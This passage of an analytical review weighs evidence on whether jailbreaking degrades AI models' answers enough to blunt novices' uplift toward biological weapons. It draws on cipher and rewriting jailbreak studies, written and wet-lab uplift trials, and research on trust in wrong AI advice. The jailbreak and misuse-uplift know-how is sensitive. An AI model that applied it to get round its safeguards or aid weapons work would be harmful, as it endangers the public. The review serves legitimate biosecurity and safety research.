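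The attacks also differed, and this may matter more. The most damaging jailbreaks in the 2025 study were rewriting attacks, and if the rewriting changes the question, a more capable model may give a good answer to the wrong question. None of the 28 jailbreaks in the later study needed a language model to rewrite anything. Most were ciphers, which leave the question intact for any model that can decode them, and more capable models are better at decoding. In transcripts from three of the models, success at decoding was closely related to the accuracy of the answers.

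The trend that Zhu and colleagues found therefore depends heavily on their choice of jailbreaks. For jailbreaks that did not use ciphers, the accuracy loss fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and most of them caused a loss of less than 10% in the more capable models. For the complex ciphers, the loss fell gradually across the whole range of models. A different selection of attacks could have produced a steeper trend, or almost none. The loss can also vary widely between attacks on the same model. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another.

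The two studies also differed in whether the jailbreaks had to overcome a refusal. The 2025 study first made its models refuse the questions, while Zhu and colleagues used questions that the Claude models would answer without a jailbreak. If overcoming a refusal makes answers worse in a way that the jailbreak's wording alone does not, Zhu and colleagues would have missed it. They acknowledge assuming that the losses would be similar on harmful requests.

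The difference in scoring probably did not cause the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues counted unanswered questions as wrong, while the 2025 study left them out. This should have made the losses in Zhu and colleagues' later study look larger.

### Other developers' models

The 2026 study tested only Anthropic models. Zhu and colleagues expect the general trends to hold for other developers' models and ask other researchers to check, but no replication appears to be public as of December 2026.

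Some indirect evidence comes from research that did not involve jailbreaks. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) reworded harmless reasoning puzzles in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. In one type of puzzle, the model had to work out where a person ended up after a walk, and the reworded version added detours that cancelled each other out. Accuracy fell by an average of 47% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 27% for the newer GPT-5, and 22% for o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI trained specifically for reasoning.

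These results support the idea that disguising a question makes it harder for models to reason about, including models other than Claude. They also suggest that newer models and those trained to reason handle disguised questions better. But some of the reworded puzzles took more steps to solve, and others were ambiguous. One example replaced "brother" with "sister-in-law's husband", who need not be a brother. A careful person would probably have done worse on the new versions too, so only part of the drop comes from the models' difficulty with unfamiliar wording.

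Stronger Claude models have also come out since the study. On four of the five benchmarks, the accuracy loss was already about 6% or less for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, and it is probably not much larger for its successors. The loss on CloningScenarios is harder to predict. It fell from 31% for Haiku 4.5 to 17% for Opus 4.6, then rose to about 25% with maximum thinking, because the extra thinking raised the normal score by 21 points but the jailbroken score by only about 10.

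## How much do novices gain on written biology tasks?

The loss of accuracy from jailbreaking can limit misuse by novices only if AI would otherwise have helped them. On written biology tasks, two studies of 2023 models found little or no help. A study of 2025 models found that novices with AI were right more than three times as often as novices with only the internet.

Only some of these trials had safeguards on. In those trials, the scores already reflect any performance lost to refusals and workarounds, but that loss is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that held participants back.

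### Little gain from the models of 2023

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams to act as attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. There were 12 main teams of three people and four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had an unnamed chatbot, either "LLM A" or "LLM B". Each person could work for up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Specialists in biology and security then scored the plans' feasibility from 1 to 9.

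The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. This 0.22-point gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The study was large enough to detect a difference of about one point, but Mouton and colleagues estimate that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect one as small as 0.22. No plan in either condition scored in the range the researchers labelled satisfactory.

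This is weak evidence about novices, because the researchers aimed to include someone with biology experience on every main team. Two extra teams had little knowledge of either biology or language models, and they finished last and third from last among all 15 teams. Both had a chatbot, and no similarly inexperienced team worked with the internet alone, so we can't tell whether the chatbots helped them.

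The models' safeguards were on, although the teams received some guidance on jailbreaking. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users mostly went back to the internet. LLM B answered more readily, sometimes after four or five attempts, but its teams averaged 2.96, compared with 3.64 for LLM A's. One team that was pleased with LLM B's information received the lowest score of the 12. Mouton and colleagues suggest that LLM B's users may have relied on inaccurate answers or lost time checking them.

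But LLM B's teams did not score significantly lower than the internet-only teams, and the researchers had no unrestricted version of LLM B for comparison. The result therefore doesn't show that working around the safeguards made LLM B's answers worse.

Partway through, the researchers added a team skilled at jailbreaking but with little background in biology. This team got the highest score, 5.24. After reading the chat logs, the researchers concluded that it did well because it read the scientific literature carefully, not because of jailbreaking. Its score was also probably too high, because its plan skipped a formal review that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. The same reduction would have put it below the best of the main teams.

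OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) individually tested 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five questions about different stages of creating a biological threat, spending about 20 to 30 minutes on each. Specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

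GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made, since more comparisons make it more likely that one will look significant by chance. OpenAI acknowledged that it would have found a significant difference if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says the study's critics objected mainly to the correction. With only 25 people in each condition, the study could detect only very large effects, so it is better to treat the result as inconclusive than as evidence that GPT-4 didn't help.

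Safeguards could explain why the students gained less than the experts, but the experts' greater knowledge of biology and more detailed questions could explain it just as well. Only the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly. The students had the ordinary version, and about 10% of their conversations included a refusal or technical error, compared with about 1% for the experts. Students also spent time trying to get round the refusals. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have had to give the research version to some of the students.

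The marking scheme also gave participants no points for more advanced steps in a part of the task if they had missed a preliminary step. Walsh points out that someone who made one early error and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. This makes the scores a poor measure of knowledge, but the scheme reasonably represents a process in which an early failure ruins the later steps.

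Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on written biology tests. They now clearly outscore the experts on most of these tests, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

### A larger gain with 2025 models

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets of biology problems. Ten, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, spent two months on multiple-choice and short written questions. They alternated between working with AI and with only the internet. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, with or without AI. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task.

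The AI users could consult several models and compare their answers. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. All the models had their ordinary safeguards on.

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight task sets. The table shows three of the largest gains and the one exception. The last column gives the percentage by which the AI users' score would have to fall to match the internet-only score.

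| Task | Internet only | With AI | Fall that would erase the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 82% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 75% |
| One coding task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% | 79% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | No gain |

Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate. That wording is misleading, because 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong:

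odds = accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

Novices without AI were right about 5% of the time, after a statistical adjustment for variability, which gives odds of about 0.053 (0.05 ÷ 0.95). Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219 with AI. That is an accuracy of about 18% (0.219 ÷ 1.219), roughly three and a half times the accuracy without AI. The paper gives the figure as "over 17%", and the small difference comes from rounding. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which would put accuracy with AI between about 12% and 27%, starting from 5%.

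Even with AI, the novices got most of the questions wrong. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post written with the help of several chatbots, argues that the headline figure is misleading because their absolute competence remained low. The criticism is fair, because someone who answers 28% of virology questions correctly can't rely on those answers to run a project.

However, three of the task sets, including both multiple-choice tests in the table, were marked strictly. Participants had to identify every correct statement in a list and got no credit for partly correct answers. Someone guessing on a list of four statements would be right only about 6% of the time, and less often on longer lists. When the researchers measured how close the answers were to fully correct, the AI users were also ahead at every point they checked.

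These gains are large enough that novices could still benefit even if jailbreaking made a model substantially less accurate. The weakest Claude model that Zhu and colleagues tested lost about 32% of its accuracy on text-only VCT questions when jailbroken. If a novice's score fell by the same proportion, which it might not, it would drop from 27.7% to about 19%, still more than three times what novices scored with the internet alone.

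Safeguards may also have lowered participants' scores in Zhang and colleagues' study, but probably not by much. Most AI users gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, perhaps because many questions did not trigger them. *Novice Uplift?* probably goes too far in arguing that only the Long-Form Virology task was likely to trigger them, because models working alone also refused some questions in other task sets. Still, the study mostly measured what novices gain from models that answer their questions.

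The same post attributes most of the difference from earlier studies to the generous time limits. Time may have contributed, since OpenAI's participants spent only 20 to 30 minutes on each question. But the teams in the RAND study had up to 80 hours per person and gained nothing measurable from their chatbots. Better models are a more likely explanation, although the tasks also differed.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to other novices. Six of the eight task sets relied on the same ten people. Some participants had worked on testing language models or writing prompts for them, so they may have got more out of the models than most novices would.

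### Experts and models working alone

Four of the task sets had scores from experts who used the internet but not AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The novices scored 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 31.0% for experts, and 27.7% on the VCT, compared with 22.2%. Experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology techniques, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

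Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on the tests for which both scores appear here. Some of the novices' advantage may therefore come from the extra time. The results support the claim that novices with AI can answer difficult questions about as well as experts working quickly without it, but not that the novices had acquired the experts' judgment.

Models working alone often outscored novices who used AI. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and the novices scored about 25%, which is 49% lower. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%, which is 30% lower. These gaps are as large as the accuracy losses from many jailbreaks, even though the novices mostly had no trouble getting answers.

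Part of the gap comes from hindsight, because the researchers could see which model had scored highest and the novices couldn't. Another part probably comes from novices overruling correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better. Deferring works well when a model is usually right, but with a jailbroken model it would carry more errors into the final answer.

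On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This is weak evidence that the novices improved on the models. The set had only 18 questions, and the researchers stopped collecting answers early because a few participants had found questions posted online.

### A long task on which AI didn't help

The Long-Form Virology task was an expert-level design problem in six parts. Novices with AI scored slightly lower on it than novices with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result matters because a long, connected task is closer to real misuse than a single exam question.

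Zhang and colleagues think AI made no difference because everyone received the key scientific paper and had up to two hours to study it first. Participants then had to interpret a document, not find it. If this explanation is right, some of AI's advantage on the other tasks came from finding and condensing information that a good source could also have supplied. A novice who already had the right document would then gain less from AI, with or without a jailbreak.

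Safeguards may also have affected this result. When the researchers gave this task to four models working alone, two refused most or all of the requests. Participants could switch to a more willing model, but refusals may have slowed them down or left them with a less capable model. The study doesn't separate this effect from that of the supplied paper.

The result is also imprecise because only about 15 people did the task, so it can't rule out a moderate gain or loss from AI. The AI users did better on one of the six parts and worse on three. The participants' instructions for the final part accidentally left out a requirement, but this affected both groups, so it mainly undermines the comparison with models working alone.

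### Planning trials with novices

Anthropic's trials came closer to testing a whole project. Participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, and the other had only basic internet resources. Anthropic recruited 8 to 10 people for each group through two contracting firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on whether they dealt correctly with the key steps.

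The results changed quickly as the models improved. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its model helped novices somewhat, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Later that year, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic concluded in that model's *System card* (2025) that it could not rule out the level of uplift at which its policy requires stronger safeguards, and it released the model with those safeguards.

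This is evidence that an unrestricted model can help novices plan, but the groups were too small to measure the gain precisely. Failing to rule out a dangerous level of uplift is also a weaker finding than showing that it exists. Anthropic acted on the possibility, which is reasonable when the harm could be very large. In its separate trial with 24 people, described earlier, a jailbroken model gave no significant benefit.

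Other developers had published less. The Future of Life Institute looked for such trials in July 2025 and listed none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study the year before. Not all written planning trials show a large gain, even with recent models. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift for novices in only one of four weapons domains.

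### Planning trials with biologists

Anthropic's more recent planning trials have tested biologists with PhDs. In a 2025 trial, they scored about twice as high on a virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. The company then ran a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described as its most capable model at the time.

*Section 2*, an online summary of that model's safety tests, reports that average scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 out of 1 in the control group to 0.68 with an agentic version of Mythos Preview. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and no plan was fully workable.

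Fewer critical errors bring a plan closer to working, but a single one can still make it fail. If biologists with PhDs left several critical errors in their plans, novices using the same model would probably leave at least as many, because they would be less able to recognise them. This is an inference from the experts' results, and testing it would require a trial that gives novices the same task.

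The experts' gain is also an unreliable estimate of what novices would gain. Experts can ask more precise questions and discard bad suggestions, which might let them benefit more. But they start with more knowledge, which leaves them less to gain.

According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, Anthropic already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy known chemical or biological weapons. Partly for that reason, the company has moved towards testing experts, and it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could replace much scarcer expertise. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that it probably could not, but noted that the tests may have involved fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its conclusion.

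Anthropic likewise wrote in a 2026 risk report that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors, according to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This is a cautious judgment about risk, and it does not measure how much a novice gains from a 2026 model or how much of that gain would remain after a jailbreak.

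## How much do novices gain in a real laboratory?

A person who wanted to misuse biology would need to carry out a plan as well as write one. The largest public test of whether AI helps novices with practical work is the trial by Hong and colleagues. It ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. AI did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the main sequence of tasks, though it probably helped a little with some individual tasks.

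### How the trial worked

The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects, so as a group they knew more biology than the general public. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

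Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. The materials were low-risk and the tasks were biologically unconnected, so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous.

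For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked but could not ask anyone for technical help or study the methods outside the sessions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

The AI users could switch freely between the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, all without their safety filters. The models were still trained to refuse harmful requests, but they were unlikely to refuse the study's harmless tasks, so participants did not need a jailbreak.

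### What the novices achieved

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 internet users did, as did four of the 77 AI users.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 0.329 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.752 |
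| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 0.290 |

Growing cells is the only task with reasonably good evidence of a benefit. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI users succeeded at it, compared with 62.5% of the internet users (p = 0.025). AI users also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. But the researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI, and did not correct for comparing the groups on several tasks. A stricter analysis would have produced larger p-values for this task.

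More than half of the internet users also grew the cells. Hong and colleagues note that this challenges the assumption that the task is hard for novices because it depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If videos already teach much of the necessary skill, AI has less to add.

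Success rates leave out partial progress, so the researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of AI users than internet users reached each step except the final one in assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to carry through to the end. A separate analysis put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

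After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and a moderate reduction in the chance of success, but they estimated the probability of some benefit at about 85%.

The same model estimated that AI made novices 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence, even though the AI users completed it slightly less often. Only nine people completed the sequence, so the estimate also depended on results from the other tasks, and the AI group's better results at growing cells and producing the virus raised it. Using the other results this way is reasonable if AI helps about equally with every task, but the participants' records suggest that it failed at one of them.

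### What the trial could have missed

So few people in either group completed the core sequence that the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between them. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of internet users and 40.4% of AI users to complete it, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of finding a significant difference (its statistical power). The actual completion rates made that chance much lower. The biggest surprise was DNA assembly, which the researchers had assumed 58.5% of internet users would manage, but only 18% did.

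Given the internet users' completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

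The trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled a novice's chance of finishing. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result. Two more successes among the AI users would have put them ahead.

But the trial is good evidence against a very large gain. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, and even the upper end is far below the gain of almost 22 points the researchers had planned for.

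It also falls short of what most outside experts expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before they knew the results. The median forecast was that 12% of novices with only the internet and 27% of those with AI would finish. The 17 virologists in the survey were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. They overestimated even the novices without AI, so overestimating the models can't be the only reason for their error.

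The results only slightly lowered the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage, from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, because the trial tested only one of the things that would have to go wrong for such an outbreak to happen.

The gain in the laboratory was probably also smaller than the gain on written tasks. Zhang and colleagues reported a 4.16-fold gain with AI on written tasks, or roughly 3.5-fold when converted from odds to accuracy. That is still above the 0.74 to 2.62 interval for a typical laboratory task. Both studies used models from about the same period, so the models are unlikely to explain much of the gap. The comparison is rough, however, because the tasks and participants differed.

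Real misuse would be harder than the trial in some ways, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified the DNA task, and never asked anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project. It could be easier in other ways, since a determined person could spend more than eight weeks on the work and study in the evenings.

An average also may not show what the most able novices can do. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only 2% to 3% of each group would have managed both. The actual figures were at least about twice that, so successes were concentrated among a few people. Participants who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to grow the cells successfully, while prior biology experience made no visible difference. The number of people who could do the whole sequence may therefore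 depend more on how many capable people try than on how much AI helps a typical novice.

### Bad advice from the models

The participants' conversations with the models help explain why AI was more useful for some tasks than others. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, the models had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, and they often got both wrong. AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than internet users did, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

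The later reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of 60 AI users had worked with a wrong combination of DNA pieces, and that the original figures had missed most of these errors. Many people had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, so their requests counted as correct. Another four used the right pieces but the wrong method in their last attempt. Of the remaining 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 succeeded.

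This makes a lack of practical skill seem a smaller part of the problem. The success rate among people with the right materials was 12 of 56 (21%) on the original count, but it rises to 12 of 29 (41%) on the revised one. If correct advice had allowed all 60 to succeed at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right approach may also have been more careful at the bench. Practical difficulties still stopped many people, since 17 of the 29 failed even with a workable approach.

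Participants could choose the DNA pieces entirely on a computer, and we would expect a language model to help most with that kind of problem. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, described a related weakness. In its tests, models could find the genetic sequences they needed but struggled to complete a whole design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

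Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while internet users became more convinced that AI would have helped. But people can lose confidence in a model without knowing which of its answers are wrong, and many AI users were still using the wrong DNA pieces when they gave up or ran out of time.

Poor use of the models may also have limited the gains. AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image. A photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to grow the cells successfully. AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices who interacted more with a model during difficult laboratory tasks were more likely to succeed, but it published no success rates or comparison with an internet-only group. Neither finding shows whether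 using a model more would help, because people may ask more questions when they are struggling or when they are unusually persistent.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

An earlier and much smaller trial gave a more favourable result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They tried to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task took three days, and participants who failed could try once more. Five people had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1, a text-based reasoning model.

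Three of the five AI users finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five internet users. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of AI about a quarter of the time. After two attempts, four AI users and three internet users had finished. Tests confirmed proinsulin in samples from three AI users and two internet users, so completing the three days did not guarantee a product.

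When participants said they were stuck, a specialist also offered help, such as with wording another prompt, and those who could not continue received brief guidance before a second attempt. This makes it harder to tell what the novices could have done without an expert in the room. It may also have hidden some of AI's benefit, because the internet users received the same kind of help. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task did not separate the groups well because most volunteers without AI could largely complete it, but they cautioned that the staff's help may have contributed to this.

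While designing the trial, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech. It frequently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1 for the trial itself, though participants complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

The invented button caused a lot of confusion, but a novice could see that it wasn't there. A wrong choice of DNA pieces may become apparent only after days of work, and even then the novice has to work out whether the advice was wrong or they made a mistake in the lab.

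### What would a jailbreak have changed?

In the larger trial, the gain without a jailbreak was small enough for a moderate loss to erase it. If we take the estimate at face value, AI users succeeded 1.42 times as often as internet users, so their success rate would have to fall by about 30% to erase the gain (1 − 1 ÷ 1.42). For growing cells, it would have to fall by about 20%. Erasing the largest gains on written tasks would take a fall of 75% or more.

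However, a 30% loss of accuracy in the model's answers would not necessarily reduce participants' success by 30%. AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, for which participants mainly needed standard instructions. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks damaged factual recall less than multi-step reasoning, which assembling DNA requires. In the laboratory, the AI users had no advantage at assembling DNA to begin with. A jailbreak might therefore have done less damage to the models' useful advice on growing cells than to their advice on assembling DNA.

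The best jailbreaks might also have made little difference to either task. For every system it tested, AISI found jailbreaks that worked across a range of malicious requests, and it reports that the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Finding such a jailbreak can take an expert many hours, so a novice might have to use a worse one.

The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial gained little, as the argument predicts, but not because of jailbreaking. The models' ordinary mistakes and the difficulty of the practical work were enough to hold most novices back. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the loss of accuracy from jailbreaking protects anyone, though it does suggest that novices' gains in 2025 were modest even without that loss.

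### Would newer models help more?

The models in these trials are now well out of date. Developers released four new frontier models while the larger trial was running, according to Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether written tests still predict what people can do in practice.

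He also warns that trials like this one may underestimate how much AI could help a real attacker, because many participants are slow to learn to use the models well and other people may later build tools that make the models more useful. Still, he thinks the result suggests that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had thought.

Active Site has said it intends to repeat the trial, but no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have come out by December 2026. The closest evidence comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that 2026 models avoided several of the earlier mistakes and handled badly written prompts better. They expect that a new trial could find a larger gain, but their evidence concerns the quality of the models' advice, so it can't show how many more novices would succeed in the laboratory.

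After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of AI users would complete the core tasks if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low, because nearly half of the AI users who requested materials for the DNA task in 2025 ended up with the wrong pieces. If newer models reliably prevent that mistake, many more users will at least have a chance to finish.

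The accuracy lost to jailbreaking would also matter more with better models. When jailbroken, even Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost about a quarter of its accuracy on the DNA problems that Zhu and colleagues used. If a model like that helps novices assemble DNA, a jailbreak could take away some of the benefit. This was hardly possible in 2025 because there was no benefit to lose. A repeat of the trial could test this by adding a group that uses a jailbroken model, but it would need far more participants than the 2025 trial had.

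## Can novices tell when an AI's answer is wrong?

Zhang and colleagues had novices in their written biology study record their best answer so far, and their confidence in it, at regular intervals. When they said they were 100% sure, novices with AI were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for novices with only the internet.

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often that person is right. A well-calibrated person is right about 70% of the time when 70% sure. Both groups fell far short of this. Strict marking may explain part of the gap, because several tests gave no credit for nearly correct answers.

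The AI users were better calibrated. At any stated confidence above 40%, they scored higher on average than equally confident internet users. But this doesn't show that AI made them better at spotting errors. If two groups were certain of everything they wrote, the group with more right answers would look better calibrated, even though neither group could tell which of its answers were wrong. The AI users were right more often overall, which could explain at least some of their better calibration.

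The AI users were also more confident than the internet users at every stage, so they may have been confident in more wrong answers. For example, if AI users were certain of 40 answers out of 100 and internet users of 10, then at the accuracy rates above, the AI users would be certain of 22 wrong answers and the internet users of six or seven.

Zhang and colleagues analysed participants' written notes, partly with language models, and found that 83% of the AI users tried to check the models' answers. About half (52%) expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. The researchers also estimated that access to AI raised the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, though the 95% interval is wide (6 to 67) and the count may include the novices' own mistakes. These figures suggest that many novices didn't simply trust the models,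 but they don't show how often a check exposed a wrong answer.

### When it pays to defer

The earlier finding that novices scored better when they deferred more to the models is compatible with the evidence that they were bad at recognising errors, because the models usually knew more than the novices did.

In a hypothetical case, a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly and a novice with the internet answers 20% correctly. A novice who accepts all the model's answers also scores 60%. Replacing a random half of them with the novice's own answers lowers the score to 40%. Overruling the model helps only on questions where the novice is more likely to be right, and the novice has no good way to identify those questions.

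Jailbreaking makes deferring to the model a worse strategy, and the user can't see how much worse. If jailbreaking reduced accuracy by 25%, the model in this example would still get 45% right, and the novice should still defer. If it reduced accuracy by 80%, the model would get 12% right, and the novice would do better to ignore it. The two strategies are equally good when accuracy falls by two thirds. Nikolić and colleagues measured losses above and below that level, and a jailbreak's success at getting answers was a poor guide to how much accuracy was lost. A novice therefore can't conclude that the model is still worth trusting just because a jailbreak worked.

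A careful user could roughly estimate the jailbroken model's loss of accuracy by testing it on questions with known answers, but the results could mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks did less damage to factual recall than to reasoning, so a model that passes a test of textbook facts may do much worse on a problem with several steps.

Even when deferring to the AI is a novice's best option, it can still not be good enough. An answer with a 45% chance of being right beats one with a 20% chance, but most people wouldn't want to build weeks of work on either.

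However, a novice who accepts every answer loses only as much accuracy as the jailbreak takes away. The strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested reduced their most capable model's accuracy by about 2%, so an unquestioning novice using that attack would get nearly all the help the unrestricted model could give. Poor error detection makes it harder for a novice to correct the errors a jailbreak introduces, but this matters little when the jailbreak introduces few.

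### Following a model that is always wrong

The clearest experimental evidence on whether people notice bad advice comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, which were hard enough that people got only about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and could change their answers afterwards.

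The researchers had instructed GPT-4.5 to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, whether or not the answer was true. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time, or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The researchers told some students the correct answer after each conversation and gave others no feedback.

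In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. In the third, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant's answer was always wrong. The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Assistant had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
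|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Student sure and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, students who had just received four wrong answers in a row followed the fifth piece of advice about as often as students who had received four right ones, and the difference was not significant. In a survey afterwards, students rated the always-wrong assistant as making more errors than the always-right one (4 compared with 3 on a seven-point scale), but this did not change how often they followed it.

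A jailbroken model is probably most like the half-right assistant, because it will usually get some things right. Even with feedback, students who were unsure of the fifth question accepted that assistant's false claims 71% of the time. That figure comes from only 21 students, and about 40% would have switched by chance.

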